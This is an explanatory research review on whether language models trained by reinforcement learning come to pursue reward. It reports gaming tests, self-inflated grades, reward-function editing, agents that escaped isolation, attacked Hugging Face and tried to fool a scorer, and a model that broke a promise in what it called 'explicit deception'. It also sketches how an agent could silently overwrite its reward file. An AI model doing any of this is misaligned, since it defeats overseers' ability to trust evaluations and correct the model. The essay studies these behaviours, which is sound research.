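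The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But when Zhang scored both sets of models on new tasks with the larger collection of tests, the models trained on weak tests were only 0.20 points behind, well within the margin of error. Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 cases in which the weak tests had rewarded a program that the larger collection would have failed. About 48% of these programs were verifiably wrong. Some of the remaining cases reflect faults in the larger collection.

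The errors look much more like ordinary mistakes than like a shortcut. They were about as common in the first steps of training as at the end, and the model made the same ones before training. The 55 distinct wrong programs in the largest category showed no signs of deliberate cheating. Two other small models also had large shares of truly wrong programs, 45% and 63%.

This is only slightly reassuring, because the models were small, the tasks short and the training brief. Zhang cites other work in which exploitation of the grader grew as training went on. A more capable agent with more tools has more chances to find a shortcut, and the arithmetic above shows how rarely this needs to happen at the start.

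An agent may also learn what its grader accepts well before it acts on that knowledge. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately scores whether a model, in its written reasoning, checks its solution against the intended task, predicts what the evaluator will accept, and finds a way to exploit the gap. In its coding environment, the only models that cheated openly were those that could also predict the evaluator when researchers probed them directly. Ordinary instruction-following training seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety training partly kept it from showing up as cheating, so a model that doesn't cheat may still understand its grader quite well.

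### When the model writes its own score

In all these examples the grader is separate from the policy. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), the model answers a question and then writes a grade from 0 to 1 for its own answer. In one version of the experiment, this grade is the reward.

They first prove that an ideal reward maximizer would cheat in this situation. Suppose an honest step earns at most r, which is less than 1, and the agent can always award itself 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount γ between 0 and 1. An agent that awards itself 1 at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could earn. An agent that takes one honest step and then cheats earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so cheating is always better.

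That is a claim about the best possible policy, and training may not find it. To see whether it does, Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. They used REINFORCE for 500 rounds in three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model only answers, and an outside measure of accuracy supplies the reward.
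- In the condition they call "honest", the model also grades itself, but the reward is still the outside measure.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade is the reward.

The effect was largest for Llama on the summaries. In the selfgrade condition its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Accuracy here measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, not the share of summaries that were right. On film reviews, where the right answer is much clearer, grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and inflate the score at the same time.

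Even in the honest condition, grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55. This kind of training wouldn't fix the problem, because the reward doesn't depend on the grade. The policy-gradient update to the grade is therefore zero on average, as it is when a coin toss decides the reward. The honest condition removes the reward for inflated grading but doesn't reward accurate grading.

Africa and Ting call the selfgrade result wireheading, which is accurate in the sense that the model controls the measurement. The result is weaker evidence about what the models want. A high grade always gets more reward than a low one, so the update would make high grades more common even in a network with no concept of reward. The model is also prompted to give a grade, so it doesn't have to look for a way to control its reward.

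Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested models that had to look for their reward. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery, and then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Some people found it alarming that this happened at all, since the researchers had never trained the model on this final step. Turner considers the same result evidence for his side, because the model had access to an obviously broken reward function and almost always left it alone. The model is now more than two years old, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems.

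### Cheating in recent evaluations

In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, but the model cheated too often for the measurement to work. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases, the model sought information about hidden tests or obtained concealed code that revealed the answer.

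The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The table shows how much a score can differ from a model's ability when the model looks for gaps in the grading. It doesn't show whether the model was aiming for the score, because METR defines cheating by what a model does, whatever its reasons.

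METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives more detail on agents' reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large batch of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

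Within hours, the agents worked out how to get their flags without breaking into anything. As far as METR knows, submitting these flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way, though OpenAI had no such check. For several days, the agents tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to mislead it, and METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face resulted mainly from this effort.

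To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had AI tools label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the tools had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

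Still, the episode separates seeking the flag from seeking a passing score, which usually go together. These agents already had the flag, and an agent that wanted only the flag would have stopped there. They carried on because they thought it wouldn't count, so their behavior followed a false belief about the grader. There are two reasons for caution. The instructions had told the agents that any other approach would fail, so part of the belief came from the prompt. Also, this was a benchmark, and although a score like this would serve as reward in training, it may not have been used that way here.

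Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit well with the idea that each was pursuing its own score. Several risked or abandoned their own tasks to collect information that could only help other agents. A few of these reasoned that they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. Another agent backed out of a risky experiment after estimating that the experiment was more likely to spoil its own result than improve it. Many others shared their findings with no clear benefit to themselves, and helping other agents was labeled as a motive for 21 of the 100.

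Many of the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, but METR found little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read both. METR suggests that the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, training put this knowledge about graders into their weights. METR also says they may have gotten the idea from the benchmark paper.

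### Turner's objection

Turner had already argued in 2025 that the cheating seen up to then was no evidence that models pursue reward. He blames the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which people have used since 2016 for two different behaviors. One is specification gaming, in which a model earns reward by satisfying the letter of a scoring rule but not its intention, for example by writing the expected test outputs into a program. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner thinks that almost all the cheating people had observed was specification gaming, and that his original essay was about the second behavior.

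In an earlier comment, posted as TurnTrout, Turner discussed a training run in which a monitor searched a model's reasoning for mentions of things like reward functions. The monitor flagged only a few hundred samples, and most of those were false alarms. Turner accepted that the model was optimizing for passing the tests, but he saw no statement that it wanted to pass them to get a high reward. Someone replied that there were far too few examples to conclude that the models wanted reward, or anything else, and asked to see reasoning from several models in several settings.

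Even a model that mentions reward might not want it. Turner lists four things a model could mean by writing that it should do something to get a higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AI systems. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last possibility.

The replies mostly accept the distinction but question how much it matters. One participant thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" and will do strange new things to solve it, including things training never rewarded. To this participant, the models' idea of solving the task seemed closer to what the grader rewards than to what people intend. The participant doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but expected a stronger version of this drive to solve the task to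 be dangerous for much the same reasons as pure reward-seeking.

Another participant asked what anyone should do differently, since a model that games its tests and a model that wants reward behave alike unless they get a chance to change the reward directly, and a model in ordinary use may have no reward to change. The answer was that the distinction affects where to put effort. If a model wants reward, it matters more to make the reward function hard to fool and less to worry that the model has picked up some unrelated goal. Models that keep learning while in use might also have a reward signal during that use.

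A third objection is that the line is hard to draw. An AI system that was asked to make a program run faster overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. One participant thought this looked more like tampering with the reward than like gaming a specification. Another classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. In the terms used above, the timer is a cause of the reward in either case. The two disagree about where the causes stop and the grader begins, and an engineer could draw that line in more than one place.

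The strongest evidence against Turner would be a model that deliberately pursues reward when it could have completed the task instead, and the METR findings include no such case. The ExploitGym agents were trying to pass, but many of their tasks could not be passed legitimately. Still, their behavior is hard to describe as mere specification gaming in Turner's sense, because they gave up an answer that satisfied the real scorer to satisfy an imagined one.

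### What would tell the two apart

To tell whether an agent is pursuing a correlate or the reward behind it, researchers need a situation in which the agent knows it can get one without the other. The 10 attempts in the example above don't provide one, because an agent that reads "3 passed" may believe that it has fixed the bug.

In a variant of the example, suppose the agent correctly learns that the grader will skip the visible tests and run a different, faulty test, which passes only programs that give a specific wrong answer for one input. The visible tests are out of date and require a different wrong answer for that input. No program can pass both the visible tests and the grader's test and also satisfy the user.

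| What the agent pursues | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Passing the visible tests | Return the answer in the old tests |
| Reward | Return the answer that the grader's faulty test demands |
| Fixing the bug | Return the correct answer and fail both |

The agent would have to come out of ordinary training, and the prompt couldn't tell it to aim for a high score, or it might just be following instructions. A single choice wouldn't prove much, because an agent might take a remark about the grader as a hint about what the user wants. Researchers would have to vary the wording and make the user's wishes plain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took a related approach, changing what models believe about their grader, and found that two models trained to cheat on coding tests were more sensitive to such beliefs than the original models.

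This test would still not satisfy Turner, because an agent that returns the grader's wrong answer might want the grader's approval rather than the resulting number. He has said that to change his mind, a model would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task, after standard reinforcement learning with no instructions or demonstrations that favor reward. It would have to do this more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and act on the signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. He would accept the same result in a model that had never read about AI as showing that the first model wasn't just playing the part of an AI from its reading.

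## Beliefs about the grader when no reward is in view

A model can act on beliefs about its grader without reading a score, a test result or anything else connected with the reward. Suppose a chat model in training gets a prompt that contains only a request for a recipe, and a reward model will score the recipe after the last token. If the chat model has learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, it can add chocolate for that reason.

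The model in this example has a belief about how the grader judges recipes in general, but it doesn't know what score its own recipe will get. A student in an exam may likewise know the marking scheme without knowing what mark they will get. The model's belief could be false, and it would still add chocolate.

### How the beliefs get into the weights

Language models learn about graders in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, their training text includes papers and forum discussions about reward models and AI training, which can describe graders the model has never encountered. Later updates can teach a model what its own grader accepts, but only by strengthening something the model has already tried. For example, a faulty checker taught the arithmetic model to write Python.

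Turner's 2022 essay discussed whether a robot might start to care about reward early in training. The robot might think that putting trash away will lead to reward, and the update would then strengthen this thought. Turner argued that, by the same reasoning, a robot putting away trash in a blue room might think that doing so will lead to the wall being blue, and come to care about blue walls. He saw no reason to consider either possibility.

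This reply works less well for a language model, because its pretraining text links good answers with reward but not with blue walls. Turner conceded this in his 2025 note. He now thinks training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward, but says experiments have to settle the question.

### Training on documents about reward hacking

Researchers can study how training documents affect a model by writing the documents themselves. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, created two large sets of fictional documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set describes Claude as driven to maximize reward and often cheating to get it, while the other describes it as trying to do what users intend and never cheating. Although the first set says that Claude cheats, neither set contains examples of it doing so. The researchers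 continued training several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

The table shows results for the largest model in a series and for Haiku, a separate, smaller model. "Reasoning about reward" is the share of responses in which the model's private notes mentioned maximizing reward as an aim.

| Model and behavior | Before the documents | After "Claude never cheats" | After "Claude often cheats" |
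|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, cheating | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Haiku, cheating | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The documents about an honest Claude reduced cheating but increased reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents describe following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward. A model that reasons more about reward may therefore cheat less if it believes that honesty will increase its reward.

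One model in the series, however, did not cheat more after training on documents about a cheating Claude, and the researchers don't know why. Serious cheating remained rare. On programming problems where Haiku could overwrite the function that tested its answer, it tried to do so in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents about cheating, compared with 0.02% without any documents. More realistic training afterwards reduced this to about zero, though some milder effects persisted.

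In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained models to be helpful, which left very little reward-seeking, and then trained them with reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. All the models cheated more afterwards, but those earlier trained on documents about a cheating Claude showed much more reward-seeking. This fits Turner's note, since the documents may have supplied thoughts that later rewards strengthened.

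The researchers call this work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model would normally read. The result also has a simpler explanation. The documents describe how Claude behaves, so a model that takes itself to be Claude may just be imitating the behavior they describe. To rule this out, the documents would have to describe only the grader.

### A model trained to please reward models

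In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower ones to answers that tell users to see a doctor. They then wrote fictional papers, memos and chat logs describing these errors and trained a model on them.

After reading about the errors, the model exploited them about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had not read the documents. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really made those errors. After this training, the model exploited these 47 much more often. It also exploited the other five more often, although no demonstration or reward had encouraged it to.

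The model could only have learned about those five errors from the documents, so it had the relevant knowledge before the second stage of training but hardly used it. The second stage seems to have taught it a general habit of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits.

A further test supports this. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing blocks of computer code, even where the code serves no purpose. The model had learned of this preference only from the prompt. When the researchers asked about an article on solar panels, it put its answer in a code block.

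The researchers deliberately gave the model this objective, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. They also trained the model to hide the objective, partly by teaching it that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training may affect a model's behavior. Three teams of auditors with access to the model's weights and training data still found the objective, but a fourth team that could only send the model messages did not.

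### Why the contrastive study uses opposed beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* looks for the same tendency in models not deliberately trained to please graders. The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behavior changes too.

The simplest way to do this would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models are often suspicious of such statements. In one trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preferred style. Another model's decision to follow the user looked like loyalty, but its stated reason was that graders would reward that decision.

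The researchers therefore put the beliefs into the weights by training on fictional documents, as Hu and Marks did. The documents describe what a grader or some other party prefers, but never how AI models respond, so a model can't simply imitate the models it reads about. Most experiments use three harmless choices of programming style. One is whether to build a list with a "comprehension", which fits on a single line, or with a longer loop. The others are whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs.

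Results from a single set of documents turned out to be misleading. If a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers call the second possibility belief transfer, and they saw it in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it documents in which European law favors comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support European law and started using comprehensions.

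*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, explains how opposed beliefs solve this problem. The researchers train one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. The first copy will write more comprehensions if the model follows the grader, and the second will write more if it follows users. If the model ignores both, or if the documents merely remind it that comprehensions exist, the two copies should behave alike.

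The researchers calculate the difference between the copies in log-odds. If *p* is the share of programs that use comprehensions, then:

logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

gap = logit(*p* in the first copy) − logit(*p* in the second copy)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds allow comparisons between features that start at very different rates. A feature that appears in 98% of programs can rise by at most two points, however strongly the model responds. In log-odds, a rise from 98% to 98.7% is about as large as one from 50% to 60%, because both multiply the odds by about 1.5. The researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't produce an infinite gap.

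### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One version learned to please graders, another to please users, and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the two copies of the grader-pleasing version differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used them.

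The results were less clear on three other sets of programming tasks, where the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader and that this version had learned its new aim less firmly than the others. It still leaned less toward the grader than the original did.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The gap in favor of the grader, averaged over its conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, was larger in both models than in the originals:

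| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python tasks. The documents never mention editing tests, and a habit of editing tests would not by itself make a model's use of comprehensions depend on whether a grader favors them. Training that rewarded cheating therefore seems to have taught these models something broader about satisfying graders, though the effect is much weaker in Kimi K2.5.

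### A broken promise and a changed belief

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap between the two sides changed comparatively little.

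Programming style has no moral importance, so the researchers ran a similar experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The model then gets a programming task that it can finish only with a certain editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

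The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it. The last column applies the formula above to these rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word in most cases. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues found the same contrast between the two checkpoints in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a report to regulators.

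In one attempt that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped there. It decided to make the promise and break it, and described this in its notes as "explicit deception". The prompt stated neither the leadership's preference nor the grader's, so the model relied on what it had read in training.

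The grader's preferences, such as for single quotation marks or honesty at any cost, were also fictional, so the model could not have learned them from earlier rewards. Reinforcement learning seems instead to have made the model more likely to act on whatever it believed about its grader. The researchers concluded that other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or recalling them more often because they reason for longer, do not adequately account for the increase.

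The study has several limits. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence about change during training comes from a single run of one model. Models did not always recall the documents in more complicated tasks, so a small gap could mean that a model had not recalled them. The comparison covers only the parties the researchers chose, and OpenAI's written rules for its models might influence behavior more than any of them. The researchers did not check broadly for other changes caused by the documents. They trained on each combination only once, although five repetitions of one combination in a smaller model gave similar rates, from 82% to 86%.

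The method may also stop working on a more capable model, which could notice that someone had planted a belief and hide its reaction. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a model that showed no gap might still seek reward.

### Unspoken thoughts about graders in Claude

The contrastive method uses a model's behavior to infer its aims. Anthropic has looked for related signs in its models' activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes and generates text. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. The contrastive study adds that this happened even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

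Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates and did not always put this reasoning into words. The card also reports that the model's awareness of graders increased during training, varied between kinds of programming environment, and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use.

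Anthropic tested whether grader awareness affects behavior by steering the model, which means altering its activations to weaken a particular internal pattern. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in programming tasks and, according to the contrastive study, lowered the reward the model earned in training. Some of that reward therefore seems to have depended on the model's internal representation of a grader, although steering can also disturb other things.

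Højmark and colleagues caution that these findings concern awareness of graders and do not directly measure reward-seeking. A model might think about its grader and still do what the user wants. The contrastive study cites other evidence from early in the training of Opus 4.8, when the model speculated in writing about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its answers to match.

### Knowing about a signal and being driven by it

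One explanation of these results doesn't require a desire for reward. In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and change their behavior to fit. For example, a guard in the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, might have read the lead researcher's earlier work and acted cruelly because he thought the researchers hoped to see cruelty. Their excited reactions could then have encouraged him to go further.

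On the demand-characteristics view, language models, like participants in an experiment, can guess what behavior is expected of them, because they have learned about evaluations from their training text. This knowledge does not make them want reward, any more than learning about the brain's reward signals makes people pursue those signals. But guessing correctly tends to earn more reward than doing the task without guessing, so reinforcement learning makes such guessing more common.

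Earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on the same o3 run fits this account. The model wrote about being evaluated in 2.0% of attempts at the early checkpoint and 20.6% at the late one, although the training between them aimed only at better performance. The demand-characteristics view explains this increase without assuming that the model had a hidden goal to protect, and it is compatible with Turner's claim that reward need not become a goal.

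The experiments separate knowing about a grader from acting on that knowledge. Marks and colleagues' model knew about the invented errors before it began to exploit them. In the contrastive experiments, a model that knew the grader's preferences but ignored them would show no gap. The late o3 checkpoint showed a large gap, so its beliefs about the grader were affecting its behavior.

The experiments can't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval. A model that wanted approval would follow the grader's preferences, but so would a model that had only formed a habit of working out what a grader is looking for and producing it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because their definition requires only that beliefs about the grader guide behavior. They also don't distinguish models that value approval for its own sake from models that use it to reach another goal.

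The demand-characteristics view predicts that a model will think less about evaluation when nothing suggests it is being evaluated. Anthropic found that grader awareness is lower in ordinary use, which is consistent with this prediction. But a model that wanted approval would also have less reason to think about graders if it believed none was present, so the finding fits both explanations.

A more informative test would let a model choose whether a grader sees its work. Suppose the model can simply finish a user's task, or go to some extra trouble to submit the same work to a grader too, and the user doesn't care about the grade. A model that wants approval has a reason to submit the work, while one that only has a habit of satisfying graders has no obvious reason to. Researchers would have to make sure that the model didn't see the extra step as part of the task.

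## Which kind of access the argument about humans requires

The disanalogy argument says that people cannot observe or control their reward signals, whereas AI systems can. This is a real contrast only if "observe" and "control" mean the same thing for both. Someone who says that people can't perceive their dopamine, but that AI systems receive a reward in training, has switched from perceiving a signal to receiving one. Nobody seems to have checked the argument for this mistake in print, so the verdicts below are original analysis, though the definitions and most of the examples come from the literature.

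### Observation and control in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines observation and control using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An observation is anything with an arrow into a decision, which means that the decision maker has that information when it chooses. Control depends on the arrows leading out of a decision. The decision can influence anything it reaches through a chain of arrows, and the decision maker may have an incentive to use this influence if the chain continues to whatever it is trying to maximize.

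One example is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the opinions, perhaps by showing upsetting posts if upset users click more predictably. It can't observe the changed opinions when it picks the posts, because they don't exist yet. The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive without hiding anything from the system, because changing the user's opinions then earns nothing.

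These diagrams cannot contain loops, so the effects of a decision, including its reward, are never among its observations. This holds for any learner, human or artificial.

The diagrams describe what the best possible policy would have reason to do, but a trained network may not have learned that policy. They also don't show how strong an incentive is.

### The two premises in each sense

People don't perceive dopamine, the closest thing they have to a reward used as a training signal, and language models trained by policy gradients don't receive their reward as input. If "reward" means the training signal, the argument is right that people cannot observe their reward but wrong that AI systems can.

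Someone could defend the premise about AI systems by counting the training program as part of the system, as Christiano seemed to do. But then a person should include the brain's learning machinery, which dopamine reaches, and the premise about people becomes false. People and language models are alike whether or not the learning machinery is counted. If anything, people have slightly more access, since dopamine also influences choices as they happen, while a reward sent to a trainer has no effect on the model until the weights change.

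When reward is an input, a reinforcement learner can differ from humans in its access to reward. Wang and colleagues' bandit network receives the exact reward for its last action as input, while nobody reads their own dopamine level. But this difference comes from how engineers built that network. Most language-model training keeps the reward out of the prompt, and an engineer who has put it there can remove it.

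The contrast also assumes that pleasure is not an observed reward. If it is, people have reward as input and most language models don't, which reverses the argument. People would then be learners who observe their reward all day and still mostly want other things, so they would be better evidence about AI systems that read their reward than the argument allows.

Both people and AI systems can observe reward correlates, so the premise about people is false for this kind of access. The two differ only in degree, in at least three ways.

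Humans and models differ in how closely the correlate tracks the reward. In the bug-fixing example, 60 of 100 attempts passed the visible tests and 50 of those earned the reward, so "3 passed" meant a reward 83% of the time. If the grader ran only the visible tests, it would mean a reward every time. Few human correlates are that reliable. The reward from a salty cracker, for example, depends on how much salt the body needs. There is also a similarity. A drop of juice that a monkey fully expects produces no dopamine burst, and a correct answer in a group where every answer is correct has an advantage of zero. In both cases, the good outcome neither strengthens nor weakens the behavior that led to it.

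The correlate also often appears closer in time to the reward for people than for models. Food, for example, is in the mouth at about the time the brain responds to it. A coding agent may see a test result hours before its reward, and a chat model writing one reply sees no result at all.

Humans and models differ most in how easily they can inspect or alter what lies behind the correlate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints searched for the grader and read it in up to a third of samples. One model found a grading script and added unrelated text-processing code because the script checked for it. A person can't open a file that lists what their hypothalamus rewards. But models get this kind of access from having tools and a carelessly stored script, and a model answering in a single turn without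 tools can inspect less of its surroundings than a young child can.

A difference of degree could still support the disanalogy argument, but only with evidence that more access leads to more pursuit of reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does, but they did not isolate the effect of showing a model its score.

### Control without observation

Observing and controlling the reward usually appear together in the argument, but a learner can do either without the other. In this table, "control" means changing the mechanism that produces the reward.

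| | Can control the mechanism | Cannot control the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Observes past rewards** | Cohen and colleagues' agent, which reads a number through a camera and can put a different number in front of it | Wang and colleagues' bandit network, which reads each payout but can't alter the odds |
| **Observes no rewards** | A coding agent that can overwrite the number sent to the trainer | A language model that answers a mathematics problem in one turn, with the checker on another machine |

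The least familiar of these cases is the agent that controls a reward it never sees. Suppose the grader saves its result to a file that the trainer reads later. During the episode, the agent starts a background program that waits for the file to appear and changes its contents to 1. The agent then finishes. The grader writes 0, the program replaces it with 1, and the trainer strengthens everything the agent did. The agent never reads either number. Redwood Research describes a similar possibility, in which an AI system overwrites the reward used for training while the logged reward stays low, so an agent that checked the log would see only the low score.

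In everyday life, people neither observe their dopamine nor control it directly, which puts them in the bottom right cell. The patients who could stimulate their own brains were in the left column. They too controlled a signal they did not observe, unless pleasure counts as a reading of it.

The claim that AI systems could tamper with their reward requires an agent to know or guess how the reward mechanism works, but not to see its output (left column, either row). *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that people can understand how such exploits would raise reward, so a future system designed to maximize reward presumably could too. Its human example is hedonic drugs. The argument is about ability and assumes the system wants reward.

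An agent might also tamper without that wish. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner quotes the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI system would probably want control of its reward button to stop anyone from using it to change the system's values. Pope calls this seeking power, not seeking reward. Such an agent might want the button never to be pressed again.

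The argument that AI systems will want reward because they can see it and people can't works only if AI systems are in the top row and people are in the bottom row. Ordinary language models trained by policy gradients are in the bottom row with people, so the argument fails for them, though its conclusion could still be true.

Wanting something doesn't in itself require the access described in any of the four cells. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system whose final goal is that a certain red button in a bunker never be pressed. The button could be made of Play-Doh, and the system doesn't need to be able to find out whether anyone has pressed it. It only has to believe that behaving well makes a press less likely. Bostrom assumed that designers could give a system a goal directly, which nobody knows how to do with today's training methods. His example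 therefore shows that a goal about something the system can't observe makes sense, but not that training would produce one.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes a case closer to present systems. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model set aside the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. It had read a description of what would earn reward but had not seen any reward itself. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

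### The button and the wire

Steven Byrnes imagines an AI agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. A wire connects the button to the agent's reward function. The agent does a task, a person approves and presses the button, current flows through the wire, and the learning algorithm receives a number. If the agent comes to want something connected with its reward, it could want any of these events.

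Byrnes expects the agent to want the button pressed, because the press is a conspicuous event it sees just before each reward. The agent would take control of the button if it could, but it wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire, even if it knew all about wiring. It judges a plan by its learned estimate of how good the result would be, and that estimate comes from past experience with button presses. Shorting the wire would destroy the thing the agent values and also change its values. If the agent did short the wire once, the reward would update the estimate, and the agent would want to do it again.

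Someone objected that this depends on the agent having just the right amount of intelligence. A dim agent would be content with videos of the button being pressed, a brighter one would care about the real button, and a still brighter one would look behind the wall. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would find that videos bring no reward and lose interest in them. He responded to the point about the brighter agent by saying that he considers himself fairly smart and still doesn't want highly addictive drugs. The objector took this as a sign that evolution, rather than learning within a lifetime, had determined what people care about.

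His essay *Reward button alignment* describes how to make an agent want the reward button. The agent should already understand the world fairly well and have no other strong source of reward. It also has to see the button being pressed, for instance on video, and experience a few presses. Telling it about the button isn't enough. So for this kind of agent, observing a correlate of the reward affects which goal it acquires, even though it doesn't need to observe the reward itself.

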